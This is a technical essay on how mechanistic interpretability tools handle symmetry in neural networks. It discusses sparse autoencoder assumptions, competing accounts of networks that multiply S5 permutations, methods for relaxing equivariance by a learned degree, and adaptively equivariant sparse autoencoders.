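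Extrinsic equivariance is harder to judge. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* proposed that it may help learning, but Wang and colleagues show that it can also hurt. Suppose the points (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1) belong to one class, and (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1) to the other. A linear classifier can separate them by the sign of the third coordinate. If its output must stay the same when that sign flips, it has to ignore the third coordinate and can classify at most three of the points correctly. The mirrored points don't occur in the data, so the symmetry contradicts no label, but it still prevents a linear classifier from separating the classes.

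These categories need some changes before they apply to analysis tools, because a tool is meant to describe the network's behaviour rather than the right answer to the task.

| Equivariance | Of a model that learns a task | Of a tool that analyses a network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer follows the rule | The network's activation follows the rule |
| Incorrect | The right answer breaks the rule | The network's activation breaks the rule |
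| Extrinsic | The transformed input never occurs | The analyst's dataset lacks the transformed input |

The same symmetry can therefore be correct for a model and incorrect for a tool that analyses it. A mug classifier should be invariant to rotation, but if the trained classifier fails on sideways mugs, a rotation-invariant tool would misdescribe it. A symmetry can also be incorrect for the model and correct for the tool. The D4-invariant digit network wrongly treats a 6 and an upside-down 6 alike by construction, so an invariant tool describes it correctly.

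The extrinsic case also changes, because the analyst can always run the network on a rotated image and check whether the rule holds, even if the image shows no real digit and so has no correct label. If she trains an exactly equivariant tool only on upright images and skips this check, all the tool's descriptions of rotated images are untested.

Real-valued activations also almost never follow a rule exactly, so a strict reading would label nearly every case incorrect. The error floor of each orbit is more useful because it measures how far the activations depart from the rule. An analyst can rank images by their error floor and look first at those where the exact rule fits worst.

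### Assumptions built into sparse autoencoders

A plain SAE has no symmetry rule, so it avoids the error floor, but it can misdescribe a network in other ways. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that how an encoder makes its code sparse limits where in activation space each latent can be active.

In a ReLU SAE, which sets negative latents to zero, each latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of JumpReLU, which also removes small positive values. Such a latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else. This condition fails for the unit that outputs 1.0 for upright images and 0.8 for sideways ones. If a latent depends on this unit alone and is active at 0.8 but not at 1.0, it must also be active at 0, when the feature is absent, so it cannot represent "present and sideways".

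TopK latents compete with one another, so their boundaries are more flexible. But TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, and Hindupur and colleagues point out that this suits only concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

They tested both limits on artificial data. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters of points near the origin and others further out, so that flat boundaries could isolate only the outer ones. They scored each latent by F1, which is 1 when a latent is active for every example of a concept and for nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a separable cluster and no more than 0.5 on an inseparable one. In another test, five concepts had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80 per cent of a concept's variance only when K exceeded the concept's dimension.

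Hindupur and colleagues also built SpaDE, an SAE that activates latents according to the input's distance from stored points. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. They don't present it as the best SAE, since it assumes that distance separates concepts. They designed the artificial data to break the older SAEs' assumptions, so the results on it show that the failures can happen but not how common they are. Still, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs did worse than SpaDE at isolating parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar.

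The choice between directions and stored points affects how many features an analyst would count in an orbit. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes SAEs that cover a curved family of activations with a few directions from those that place landmarks along it. For the circle of weekdays in the same network, one analyst might find a small group of latents spanning a plane and another might find seven separate points.

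Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, asks how to distinguish a network's behaviour from distortions that the SAE introduces. He derives conditions that an optimal dictionary must meet. One is that a latent cannot be active only when another latent is active, unless the two have identical directions. Every labrador is a dog, so an optimal dictionary cannot contain both a latent for all dogs and a latent for labradors. It may instead have one latent per breed, or a "dog" latent that is inactive for labradors. The network itself may well represent both concepts.

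The same reasoning should apply to orientation, because "sideways mug" relates to "mug" as "labrador" relates to "dog". A plain SAE trained on images in every orientation will tend to learn a separate latent for each one, even if the network has a single mug feature with a small adjustment for sideways images. Ignoring the symmetry can therefore also distort the analyst's account, since four rotated copies in a dictionary are weak evidence that the network has four separate features.

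Dorrell's conditions also provide a check. He examined about 3,700 latents from an SAE trained on one layer of GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs on text like its training data. Violations appeared when he applied the SAE to code, to French and German text, or to other layers, and they were more common in layers further from the original. An analyst could run the same check on an SAE trained on upright images and applied to rotated ones. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they describe an ideal dictionary that an actual encoder may not achieve.

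Some irregularities come from a particular SAE training run. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well while using different latents. They cite earlier findings that training an SAE twice on the same data can produce different dictionaries and different codes. If a latent responds weakly to sideways images in one run and normally in the next, the weakness probably comes from the SAE rather than the network.

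Retraining won't expose the distortions that Dorrell describes, because the training objective favours them in every run. The analyst has to check the raw activations instead. The readings of 1.0 and 0.8 come directly from the network, so an SAE can't have caused the difference between them.

### How do networks multiply permutations?

Researchers have tried to explain one family of small networks entirely through exact mathematics. The networks learn to multiply in S5, the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given permutations a and b, the network must identify ab, the result of applying b and then a. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), whose set-up follows earlier work, the network trains on 40 per cent of the 14,400 possible pairs and must work out the products of the other 8,640.

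The task is exactly symmetric in each input. Replacing a with ga changes the answer from ab to gab, and replacing b with bh changes it to abh. Researchers still disagreed about how a network with one hidden layer works, even though they know the right answer for every pair and can inspect every weight.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained the networks through irreducible representations. These are families of matrices ρ(g) that multiply as the permutations do and cannot be broken down into smaller independent families. In this account, the network stores ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them in its hidden layer to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate answer c by

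tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the "standard" representation of S5, which uses 4×4 matrices, the trace is the number of objects that a permutation leaves in place, minus one. The right answer scores 5 − 1 = 4. A candidate that agrees with ab about three of the five objects scores 2.

Chughtai and colleagues found that the standard representation and a simpler one, which records whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. They also reported finding the representations' matrices in the weights and the products of those matrices in the hidden layer.

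Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up but reached a different conclusion. Apart from the even-or-odd part, they found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices. Instead, nearly every neuron's inputs took only a few values, one for each coset of some subgroup. A typical coset is the set of all permutations that send a particular object to a particular place.

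A neuron of this kind checks whether ab sends, say, the red object to the last place. Its right input depends only on where b sends the red object, and takes the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 for the five places. Its left input depends only on which place a moves to the last, and takes the opposite values. The two cancel exactly when b puts the red object in the place that a then moves to the last. Because ReLU turns negative sums into zero, a single neuron also outputs zero for some products that send the red object elsewhere, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such checks, one for each object and place, are enough to identify any permutation.

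The output scores could not settle the dispute because the two accounts predict nearly the same scores from different mechanisms. Counting the checks that ab and c both pass gives the number of objects on which they agree, which is the trace plus one.

Stander and colleagues looked for evidence by intervening on the network. If the neurons work by cancellation, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because the absolute value keeps the information in negative sums. When they made this change, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, a drop the matrix account does not predict.

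*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both accounts were partly right. Each neuron belongs to a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had said. It also works with a finite set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange, which explains the cosets. For the standard representation, this set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The earlier accounts lacked a precise description of how the neurons combine.

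To test an explanation, Wu and colleagues use it to derive a guarantee about the network's accuracy. They build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculate how much higher it scores the right answer than every wrong one. They then find an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than this limit, the real network must be right.

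They applied this to 100 networks trained on S5. Running every input through a network took 2.20 seconds on average and showed 100 per cent accuracy. The coset explanation guaranteed an accuracy of 0 per cent for every network, while the unified explanation guaranteed 50.4 per cent on average, in 0.75 seconds. With the unified explanation, about half the networks had guarantees near 100 per cent and the rest had guarantees of zero. Inspection showed that the weights of many networks with zero guarantees departed from the explanation. For the 55 per cent of networks without a visible departure, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent.

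Here an exact symmetry saves work without hiding the network's irregularities. The idealised network is exactly equivariant in both inputs, so one run covers all 14,400 input pairs. The real network is only approximately equivariant, and the method bounds the effect of the difference. If a network departs too far from the symmetry, the guarantee breaks down, which shows researchers that they don't understand the network.

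A guarantee of zero does not refute an explanation, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because the limits used in the calculation may be too pessimistic. The interventions did not confirm the coset account either, because they gave results in the same direction when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the account could not fit.

### When is a deviation only noise?

Defenders of exact symmetry can argue that many irregularities are not worth describing, and Chughtai and colleagues provide some support. When they kept only the part of the output scores that the two representations predict, and discarded the remaining 15 per cent of the variance, the test loss fell by 70 per cent. To someone who wants to know what algorithm the network has learned, the remainder looks like noise. But an auditor would want to know about it, because it made the network perform worse than the exact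 account predicts.

A description that follows every irregularity can fit a network perfectly without being useful. Running all 14,400 pairs through a network describes its behaviour perfectly but explains nothing about how it works. Similarly, Dorrell shows that a sufficiently wide dictionary has an optimal solution with a separate entry for every data point. A symmetry rule with a different matrix for every image would also fit perfectly, but it would predict nothing about the next image.

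The error floor does not distinguish a consistent failure from noise. Suppose one unit reads 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8 at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees for every image. A second unit has the same four values, but the two lower readings fall at random orientations in each image. Both units have a floor of 0.01. Averaged over 100 images, the first unit's reading at 90 degrees is 0.1 below its mean, while the second unit's is close to its mean, with a standard error of about 0.01. The first unit's pattern is a property of the network that a better rule could include, but no rule could predict the second unit's random variation.

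Even the second pattern may not be noise, because a trained network normally gives the same output for the same image. The deviation may depend on something the analyst has not considered. For example, readings might drop for sideways mugs and rise for sideways bowls, so that the changes cancel out in the average. She should therefore repeat the calculation within each class of image that matters to her.

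She can also test whether a deviation affects the network's answer by replacing the activation with its symmetric version and running the remaining layers, much as Lenc and Vedaldi did with their fitted maps. If raising the activation from 0.8 to 0.9 on sideways images doesn't change the answer, she can probably leave the drop out of her description. In the X-ray example, the same change would make the network detect a fracture it had missed.

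## How can a method decide how far to relax a symmetry?

An analyst who finds a consistent deviation from a symmetry still has to estimate its size from a limited number of examples. If she ignores the deviation, her description is slightly wrong in every orientation. If she estimates each orientation separately, each estimate uses fewer examples and is noisier. Most methods for relaxing a symmetry fall between these two approaches.

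### How much data does a small deviation need?

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose a unit's average activation differs slightly between four orientations, and the four averages have a mean squared deviation of b² = 0.01 from their overall average. Individual activations vary around their orientation's average with a variance of 1, and the analyst has n activations, split equally between the orientations.

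A separate estimate for each orientation uses n/4 activations, so its expected squared error is 4/n. A pooled estimate uses all n activations but leaves out the deviations, so its expected squared error is 0.01 + 1/n. Pooling has the lower error when n is below 300.

She can also start at the pooled average and move a fraction s of the way towards each separate one. The expected error is then

1/n + s²(3/n) + (1 − s)²b².

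The first term is the error in the overall average, the second is noise in the estimated deviations, and the third is the part of the true deviations that she leaves out. The total error is smallest when s = b²/(b² + 3/n).

| Activations | Pooled error | Separate error | Best s | Error at best s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0433 | 0.1333 | 0.09 | 0.0424 |
| 300 | 0.0133 | 0.0133 | 0.50 | 0.0083 |
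| 3,000 | 0.0103 | 0.0013 | 0.91 | 0.0012 |

With 300 activations, pooled and separate estimates are equally good, and shrinking the deviations by half is clearly better than either. The network is the same in all three rows, so the right degree of relaxation depends on the amount of data as well as on the network. A value of s = 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that the network is "half symmetric".

### Penalties on asymmetry

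People who train models have worked on this problem for longer than interpretability researchers, because many tasks are nearly but not exactly symmetric. Their simplest solution is to penalise asymmetry. Elhag, Rusch and colleagues (2024), in *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning*, start with a network that has no built-in symmetry. For each input x with right answer y, their method, REMUL, minimises

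αℓ(f(x), y) + βℓ(f(gx), ρ(g)y),

where ℓ measures the distance between two outputs and g is a random transformation, redrawn at every training step. A larger β pushes the network towards equivariance. With α = 0 and β = 1, the method reduces to ordinary data augmentation. The researchers either fix the two weights or adjust them with GradNorm, an algorithm that balances the gradients of several losses. GradNorm responds to how strongly each term affects training, so the weights it produces are not estimates of how symmetric the task is.

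In a simulation of particles obeying Newton's laws, where the symmetry is exact, a larger β gave better predictions. An intermediate β was best for predicting how a person's body will move from motion capture data. Gravity gives human movement a preferred direction, so full rotation symmetry doesn't hold. On walking, two exactly equivariant transformers had mean squared errors of 0.1006 and 0.1085, compared with 0.0521 for a plain transformer and 0.0495 for REMUL. Most of the improvement over the equivariant networks therefore came from dropping the exact symmetry, and the penalty added a little more. The best β also differed from one small molecule to another, so a user of REMUL has to search for it by retraining.

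Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, put the preference for symmetry into the weights instead. They write each layer's weight matrix as W = A + B, where A must be equivariant and B is free. They then give both parts Gaussian priors, which adds a penalty to the loss:

‖A‖²/2σ_a² + ‖B‖²/2σ_b².

According to *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries* (2023), making σ_b much smaller than σ_a keeps the role of B minor. Suppose a layer multiplies its two inputs by 1.0 and 0.8, and the symmetry swaps the inputs. Equivariance requires equal weights, so A supplies 0.9 for both and B supplies +0.1 and −0.1. In their main tests, Finzi and colleagues set σ_a² to 100,000 and σ_b² to 1, which gives a penalty of 0.01 for B and about 0.000008 for A. Training therefore keeps B only as far as it reduces the prediction loss by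 more than it adds to the penalty. If the prediction loss is a sum over examples, this reduction grows with the dataset while the penalty stays fixed, just as the best s rises with n.

The prior favours symmetry even if σ_b is larger than σ_a, because B can represent symmetric weights too. Symmetric weights therefore have a prior variance of σ_a² + σ_b², while asymmetric ones have only σ_b².

Finzi and colleagues tested this on simulated mechanical systems. Their networks performed as well as exactly equivariant networks when the symmetry was exact, as well as ordinary networks when it was wrong, and better than both when it was approximate. On small photographs, a network with a prior favouring convolution misclassified 12.6 per cent of images, compared with 12.0 per cent for a convolutional network and 37.6 per cent for a fully connected one. But when networks predicted the movements of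 a simulated four-legged robot, the error over ten steps was higher with the prior (5.2 per cent) than without it (4.2 per cent).

Wang uses a variant that penalises the average squared output of the free part instead of its weights. This penalty is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the squared prediction error.

### Relaxed weight sharing

Another approach starts from how equivariant layers share weights. In a group convolution for C4, the weight that connects orientation h in one layer to orientation g in the next depends only on the turn between them, g⁻¹h. The connection from 0° to 90° therefore has the same weight as the one from 90° to 180°. Wang, Walters and Yu (2022), in *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics*, replace this weight with a mixture:

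Ψ(g, h) = w₁(h)Ψ₁(g⁻¹h) + … + w_L(h)Ψ_L(g⁻¹h).

Each Ψ is a bank of shared weights, and the coefficients w(h) can differ between orientations. If they are the same for every orientation, the layer is exactly equivariant. With a single bank, coefficients of 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8 weaken every connection from a sideways orientation by a fifth. More banks allow more complicated departures from equivariance, and three usually gave the best predictions. A penalty on differences between the coefficients keeps the layer as symmetric as the data allow, but the strength of the penalty does not determine the final degree of symmetry.

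To test whether the degree of relaxation follows the data, Wang, Walters and Yu simulated ten sets of smoke plumes, varying from set to set how much the force lifting the smoke differed between directions. The equivariance error of their relaxed network followed that of the data more closely than an ordinary convolutional network's did, while a strictly equivariant network's equivariance error was always zero. In a separate test on smoke with approximate rotation symmetry, the relaxed network's error in predicting later moments was 0.80, compared with 1.05 for the strict network and 1.21 for the ordinary one. On ocean currents, all three networks did about equally well.

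An accurate model must have roughly the same degree of symmetry as its target. Suppose the model's output is never further than c from the target, and ρ(g) preserves lengths. Its outputs for x and gx are each off by at most c, so its largest equivariance error differs from the target's by at most 2c. If the target's largest error is 0.5 and c is 0.1, the model's must lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Wang, Walters and Yu prove a looser version of this bound. The bound also applies when the target is a network's activation and the model is an analysis tool, so high fidelity on every input already limits how far the tool's largest equivariance error can be from the activation's.

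### Learning a degree for each layer

Training loss alone cannot set the degree. A relaxed network can compute everything that its strictly equivariant version can, so relaxing a symmetry never worsens the best possible fit to the training data. van der Ouderaa, Immer and van der Wilk (2023), in *Learning Layer-wise Equivariances Automatically using Gradients*, therefore use a different criterion. Like Finzi and colleagues, they add a free part to each equivariant layer, with a prior variance σ² that makes the layer strictly equivariant when it is zero. They then choose the variances that maximise the marginal likelihood,

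p(data | σ) = ∫ p(data | θ) p(θ | σ) dθ,

which is the probability of the training data averaged over all the weights θ that the prior allows. A large σ² spreads the prior over many weights that fit badly, which lowers the average. A small σ² excludes weights that the data may require.

In the example with four orientations, let S be the mean squared deviation of the separately estimated averages. Noise alone contributes 3/n to S on average. If the noise and the prior are both Gaussian, the marginal likelihood is highest at b² = S − 3/n, or at zero if that difference is negative. With 300 activations, 3/n is 0.01, so S = 0.02 gives b² = 0.01 and a best s of 0.5. If S is 0.008, the estimate of b² is zero and the method selects exact symmetry, whereas minimizing the training loss would never select it.

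Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so Van der Ouderaa and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. This turns the criterion into a measure of fit plus a penalty for complexity.

They tested the method on handwritten digits placed in one of four quadrants of an image. A convolutional network scored 99.4 per cent when it had to name only the digit, but 24.7 per cent when it also had to name the quadrant. The lower score is about what it would get by reading the digit correctly and guessing the quadrant. A fully connected network scored 95.1 per cent on the harder task. The network with learned degrees scored 98.9 and 99.0 per cent on the two tasks.

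On small photographs, the free parts shrank to almost nothing in most layers. The exceptions were always near the end of the network, where designers often use fully connected layers anyway. The method can also choose between several groups, but the researcher must list them in advance.

### A constraint that tightens during training

Manolache, Chamon and Niepert (2025), in *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization*, start with a flexible network and gradually make it equivariant. Their method is called Adaptive Constrained Equivariance (ACE). Layer i computes an equivariant part plus γᵢ times a free part, with γᵢ = 1 at the start and γᵢ = 0 as the goal. At each step, training adjusts γᵢ and a multiplier λᵢ:

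γᵢ ← γᵢ − η(∂J/∂γᵢ + λᵢ)

λᵢ ← λᵢ + η′γᵢ.

J is the prediction loss, and η and η′ are step sizes. While γᵢ is positive, λᵢ grows and pushes γᵢ down harder, so nobody has to write a schedule. If the data break the symmetry, γᵢ may keep oscillating around zero, or λᵢ may settle at a nonzero value. Manolache and colleagues treat either result as evidence that exact symmetry is too strict. They then require only |γᵢ| ≤ uᵢ and add (κ/2)uᵢ² to the loss for each layer, so that training sets the allowance uᵢ.

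The allowance still depends on κ, which they set to 1 throughout. Suppose the prediction loss for one layer is (γ − 0.2)²/2, which is lowest at γ = 0.2. Adding the penalty moves the best value to 0.1 when κ = 1 and to 0.02 when κ = 9. The scale of the free part also matters. Doubling the free part and halving γ leaves the layer unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so γ alone does not measure asymmetry.

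In motion capture of a runner, ACE with allowances reduced the mean squared error from 0.353 to 0.238. But the network's equivariance error also fell close to zero by the end of training, so some of the gain may have come from easier training. The particle simulation supports this explanation. Its symmetry is exact, yet using ACE to temporarily relax a strictly equivariant network during training still reduced the error from 0.0056 to 0.0038. Better task performance after relaxing a symmetry is therefore weak evidence that the target lacks that symmetry.

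The two methods that set a degree for each layer also put the asymmetry in different layers. In the runner experiment, the early layers had the largest allowances, but van der Ouderaa and colleagues found free parts only near the end. The tasks and architectures differ, so an analyst probably can't predict from either result which layers of another network will be least symmetric.

### Estimating the degree for a frozen network

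All of these studies train models to perform tasks, and none applies its method to a tool for analysing a frozen network. The analyst's problem is easier in one important respect, because she can record the network's true activation for any transformed input. She can therefore estimate the degree of symmetry directly instead of tuning it for performance on a task.

She can also compare the same image in different orientations. In the illustration, suppose that 0.96 of the variance comes from differences between images, which stay the same across orientations, and 0.04 is specific to an image in one orientation. If she puts 75 images into all four orientations, she again has 300 activations, but the shared differences cancel when she compares orientations. The noise in the estimated deviations drops from 0.01 to 0.0004, and the best s rises from 0.5 to 0.96, so she can follow the network's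 irregularities much more closely.

The methods carry over to different extents.

| Method | Possible counterpart in a tool | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on asymmetry (REMUL) | Penalise errors on transformed inputs | The target must be the network's actual activation, not the one an exact rule predicts |
| Prior on a free part | Add a penalised correction to a fixed rule ρ(g) | The analyst needs a plausible fixed rule |
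| Relaxed weight sharing | Let each feature's direction depart slightly from the shared rule | Many more parameters |
| Marginal likelihood | Estimate the size of the correction from paired activations | The result depends on assumptions about the noise |
| Tightening constraint (ACE) | Shrink the correction gradually during training | Easier training does not guarantee fidelity |

The prior on a free part is probably the most natural choice for fitting ρ(g). The analyst writes the matrix as P + R, where P is a textbook rule such as the shift in the four-unit layer, and penalises the size of R. For the layer whose second unit gives 7/9 of the normal response, R needs just two nonzero entries, −2/9 and 2/7. Penalising the whole matrix instead would shrink the rule towards zero. If a quarter-turn matrix comes out 5 per cent too small in every direction, an activation has 81 per cent of its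 original length after a full turn. Fitting a matrix to activations is also simple enough that the marginal likelihood has an exact formula when the noise and prior are Gaussian.

A single R changes the rule for every feature. If the network responds weakly to one feature in one orientation, the analyst can instead give each feature i its own correction Rᵢ(g), so that its direction is ρ(g)Dᵢ + Rᵢ(g), and penalise each correction. A very strong penalty restores the shared rule, and no penalty gives the independent blocks of Gorton's crosscoder.

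This flexibility makes it easy to fit noise, as Lenc and Vedaldi found with ordinary least squares. With 200 pairs of 256-dimensional activations, some matrix will usually fit every pair exactly, even if the analyst shuffles the partners. She therefore needs to test the matrix on held-out images, and she should keep all versions of an image on the same side of the split. Otherwise, she could fit the matrix on an image's turn from 0° to 90° and test it on the same image's turn from 90° to 180°, and the two pairs would share the 90° activation. If she uses held-out images to choose the penalty strength, she needs a third set to measure the final error, because the best of twenty settings will have a low error partly by luck.

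She can also check whether a correction is repeatable by estimating it separately on each half of the images. In the illustration, she would multiply each orientation's deviation in one half by its deviation in the other and average the four products. The noise in the two halves is independent, so the expected result is b² = 0.01, with no noise term to subtract. If two independently fitted versions of R show no similarity, she has no good reason to keep the correction.

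Held-out transformations provide a different test. For example, an analyst can check whether applying the quarter-turn matrix twice predicts the activations for a half turn. The analyst also has to choose transformations that could reveal a failure. Wang studied three-dimensional scenes in which the vertical direction breaks the rotation symmetry. Rotations about the vertical leave that direction unchanged, so a strictly equivariant network could fit them perfectly. Wang therefore used rotations about random axes. Testing a photograph classifier only on left-right flips would have the same problem as testing only rotations about the vertical, because a flipped photograph is still upright.

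### When the group is unknown

Every method described so far requires a list of candidate groups. The list is easy to supply for rotated images, but for other data the analyst may not know which transformations to try. Symmetry discovery methods search for the group itself.

Yang, Dehmamy and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Symmetry Discovery*, build on an earlier method called LieGAN. It trains two components against each other. A generator transforms data points, and a discriminator tries to tell the transformed points from the originals. If the discriminator can't tell them apart, the transformations preserve the distribution of the data and are candidate symmetries. The generator produces its transformations from learned matrices L:

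π(g) = exp(w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …),

where the coefficients w are random numbers. Each L describes a tiny step, and the matrix exponential turns it into a full transformation. For example, if L has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), then exp(tL) is a rotation by the angle t. To look for equivariance instead of a symmetry of the data alone, the method transforms inputs and outputs together.

LieGAN finds only linear transformations of the data. Yang and colleagues extend it with LaLiGAN, which adds an encoder that maps the data to a new latent space and a decoder that maps them back. A transformation of the data then has three steps:

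x → decode(π(g) encode(x)).

Training combines the contest between generator and discriminator with a reconstruction loss. In a simulated chemical reaction, the encoder compressed each state from 10,000 numbers to two, and the method found a matrix L with rows (0.06, −3.07) and (3.05, −0.04). This is nearly a multiple of the rotation matrix above, so the system moves around a circle in the latent space. LaLiGAN also found more accurate symmetries than LieGAN for a pendulum and a predator-prey model. For the pendulum, the equivariance error was 0.0040 with LaLiGAN and 0.0063 with LieGAN.

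Yang and colleagues report that the method can also find false symmetries. If the encoder puts all the data on a line where both coordinates are equal, a matrix L with rows (2, −2) and (−1, 1) has no effect on the points. The discriminator detects no change, but the "symmetry" gives no information about the data. The method can also miss real symmetries, because a linear map cannot rotate a circle around a centre that isn't at the origin. Yang and colleagues reduce these problems by forcing the encoder's outputs to differ from each other and by centring each batch of data.

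When applied to a network's activations, such a method can find symmetries that do not correspond to any change in the input. For example, if the activations form a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in every direction, every rotation preserves their distribution. The analyst therefore has to include the inputs or outputs in the search, or test each candidate symmetry on pairs of activations afterwards.

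One objection to adding another latent space is that the analyst must then interpret it too. Suppose the four versions of an image produce activations at 0, 70, 180 and 290 degrees around a circle. A flexible encoder can move them to 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, where a quarter-turn rule fits perfectly. The irregularity is now inside a nonlinear encoder, where it is much harder to see. A direction in the new space may also correspond to a curve in the original activation space, in which case the analyst can no longer add a feature to an activation with a fixed vector.

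The extra space can still be worthwhile when no matrix describes the symmetry, as in a layer that outputs squared quantities. In the chemical simulation, a three-dimensional latent space with a learned symmetry gave linear equations of motion, while one without it gave equations with many second-order terms. A reasonable compromise for an analysis tool is to use discovery only to suggest a group. The analyst can then fit an ordinary matrix for that group in the original activation space, and use the more complex map only if it predicts held-out activations substantially better.

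## How does an adaptively equivariant sparse autoencoder work?

For rotated images, the analyst already knows the group, so she can fit a matrix for it and train a dictionary on the same layer. Erdogan and Lucic (2025) built an equivariant SAE around this idea in a paper originally titled *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, which they expanded in 2026.

An adaptively equivariant sparse autoencoder has two parts. The first is an SAE that receives the activation of an image in any orientation. Training pushes it to produce the same latents for every orientation and to reconstruct the canonical activation. The second is a matrix M that restores the orientation. For C4, M represents one quarter turn, so applying it p times predicts the activation after p quarter turns.

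### Fixed strengths and moving directions

The design rests on the extended linear representation hypothesis, in which feature strengths stay fixed as the input turns while directions move. With the constant offset b that most SAEs include, it becomes

ψ(gx) = ρ(g)b + Σ zᵢ(x)ρ(g)Dᵢ

for a canonical image x. The matrix acts on each term of the sum separately, so the offset turns along with the directions and the strengths don't change.

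The extended hypothesis therefore claims that canonical activations are sparse sums of features and that one matrix per transformation predicts how activations change. Either claim can fail without the other. A network with built-in equivariance satisfies the second even if its activations are not sparse sums of features. A layer that outputs squares may have sparse canonical activations but no matrix that predicts how its activations change. The analyst can test the second claim before training an SAE by fitting a matrix to the raw activations.

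Yao, Li and Liu (2026) use the same algebra in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, but to study which changes of coordinates leave a claim about features intact. If an analyst rewrites every activation h as Ah + t, for any invertible matrix A, she can replace each direction Dᵢ with ADᵢ, adjust the offset and keep all the strengths. This always works because she chooses the change herself. But when she rotates an image, the network determines how the activation changes, and there may be no matrix that describes that change.

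The extended hypothesis also helps to choose between descriptions that fit equally well. In the original four-unit layer, a plain SAE can describe the edge in every orientation with four directions, one per orientation, using one at a time. It can also use seven directions, three at a time. One of them, (1, 1, 1, 1), is active in every orientation, and the others record which way the edge faces. The upright activation is then

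(0.9, 0.1, 0, 0.1) = 0.275(1, 1, 1, 1) + 0.45(1, 0, −1, 0) + 0.175(1, −1, 1, −1).

Both descriptions are exact, but only one has a general "edge" feature. Erdogan and Lucic argue in the 2026 version that symmetric data make this kind of ambiguity worse. Under their hypothesis, a third description that uses one direction and one rule for turning it is preferable.

### One image, one quarter turn

In the version of the four-unit layer where the second unit gives only 7/9 of its proper response, the upright image produces (0.9, 0.078, 0, 0.1), and the same image after a quarter turn produces (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0). Suppose the analyst runs the turned image through a trained tool.

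1. The encoder receives (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0) and activates one latent, for an edge. The upright image would activate the same latent at the same strength.
2. The decoder multiplies that strength by the latent's direction and produces (0.88, 0.07, 0, 0.09). This approximates the upright activation, although the encoder received the turned one.
3. The analyst tells the tool that the image has had one quarter turn, so p = 1.
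4. The tool multiplies the decoder's output by M. If M has learned the modified shift, the result is (0.09, 0.684, 0.09, 0), which is close to the activation that the network computed.

The squared error is about 0.00056 for the upright activation and 0.00044 for the turned one. They differ because this M shrinks the value moving into the second place and stretches the value moving out of it. If M were orthogonal, the two errors would be equal.

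In general, the final error has two sources. Write aₚ for the network's activation after p quarter turns and â for the decoder's output. Then

aₚ − Mᵖâ = (aₚ − Mᵖa₀) + Mᵖ(a₀ − â).

The first bracket is the error of the symmetry rule, which would remain even if the SAE were perfect. The second is the SAE's own error, transformed by M. An analyst who finds a large error on sideways images can calculate the two separately. If the first is larger, a wider dictionary will not help much.

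### Three ways to train the SAE

Erdogan and Lucic use three training losses, each giving a different version of the tool. Let z(a) be the latents the encoder produces from activation a, and let S(a) be the decoder's output. In their simplest form, the losses are as follows.

| Loss | What training minimises | Weights that the symmetry requirement updates |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | ‖S(aₚ) − a₀‖² | Encoder and decoder |
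| Latent | ‖S(a₀) − a₀‖² + λ‖z(aₚ) − z(a₀)‖² | Encoder |
| Output | ‖S(a₀) − a₀‖² + λ‖S(aₚ) − S(a₀)‖² | Encoder and decoder |

The canonical loss trains the SAE to reconstruct the canonical activation from an activation in any orientation, with no separate symmetry term. The other two losses combine ordinary reconstruction of the canonical activation with a penalty on differences between orientations. The latent penalty cannot change the decoder, because the latents are computed before the decoder runs. None of the three losses changes M.

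With λ = 1, the value that Erdogan and Lucic chose, the canonical loss is at most twice the output loss, because ‖u + v‖² is at most 2‖u‖² + 2‖v‖² for any two errors u and v. Neither loss guarantees that the upright and sideways mug will activate the same latents, because a dictionary with more directions than the activation has dimensions can produce the same output from different codes.

The latent loss addresses that problem directly, but it depends on scale. Halving every latent and doubling the length of every dictionary direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts the latent penalty to a quarter. Unless training fixes the lengths of the directions, the penalty can fall without the latents becoming more alike relative to their size.

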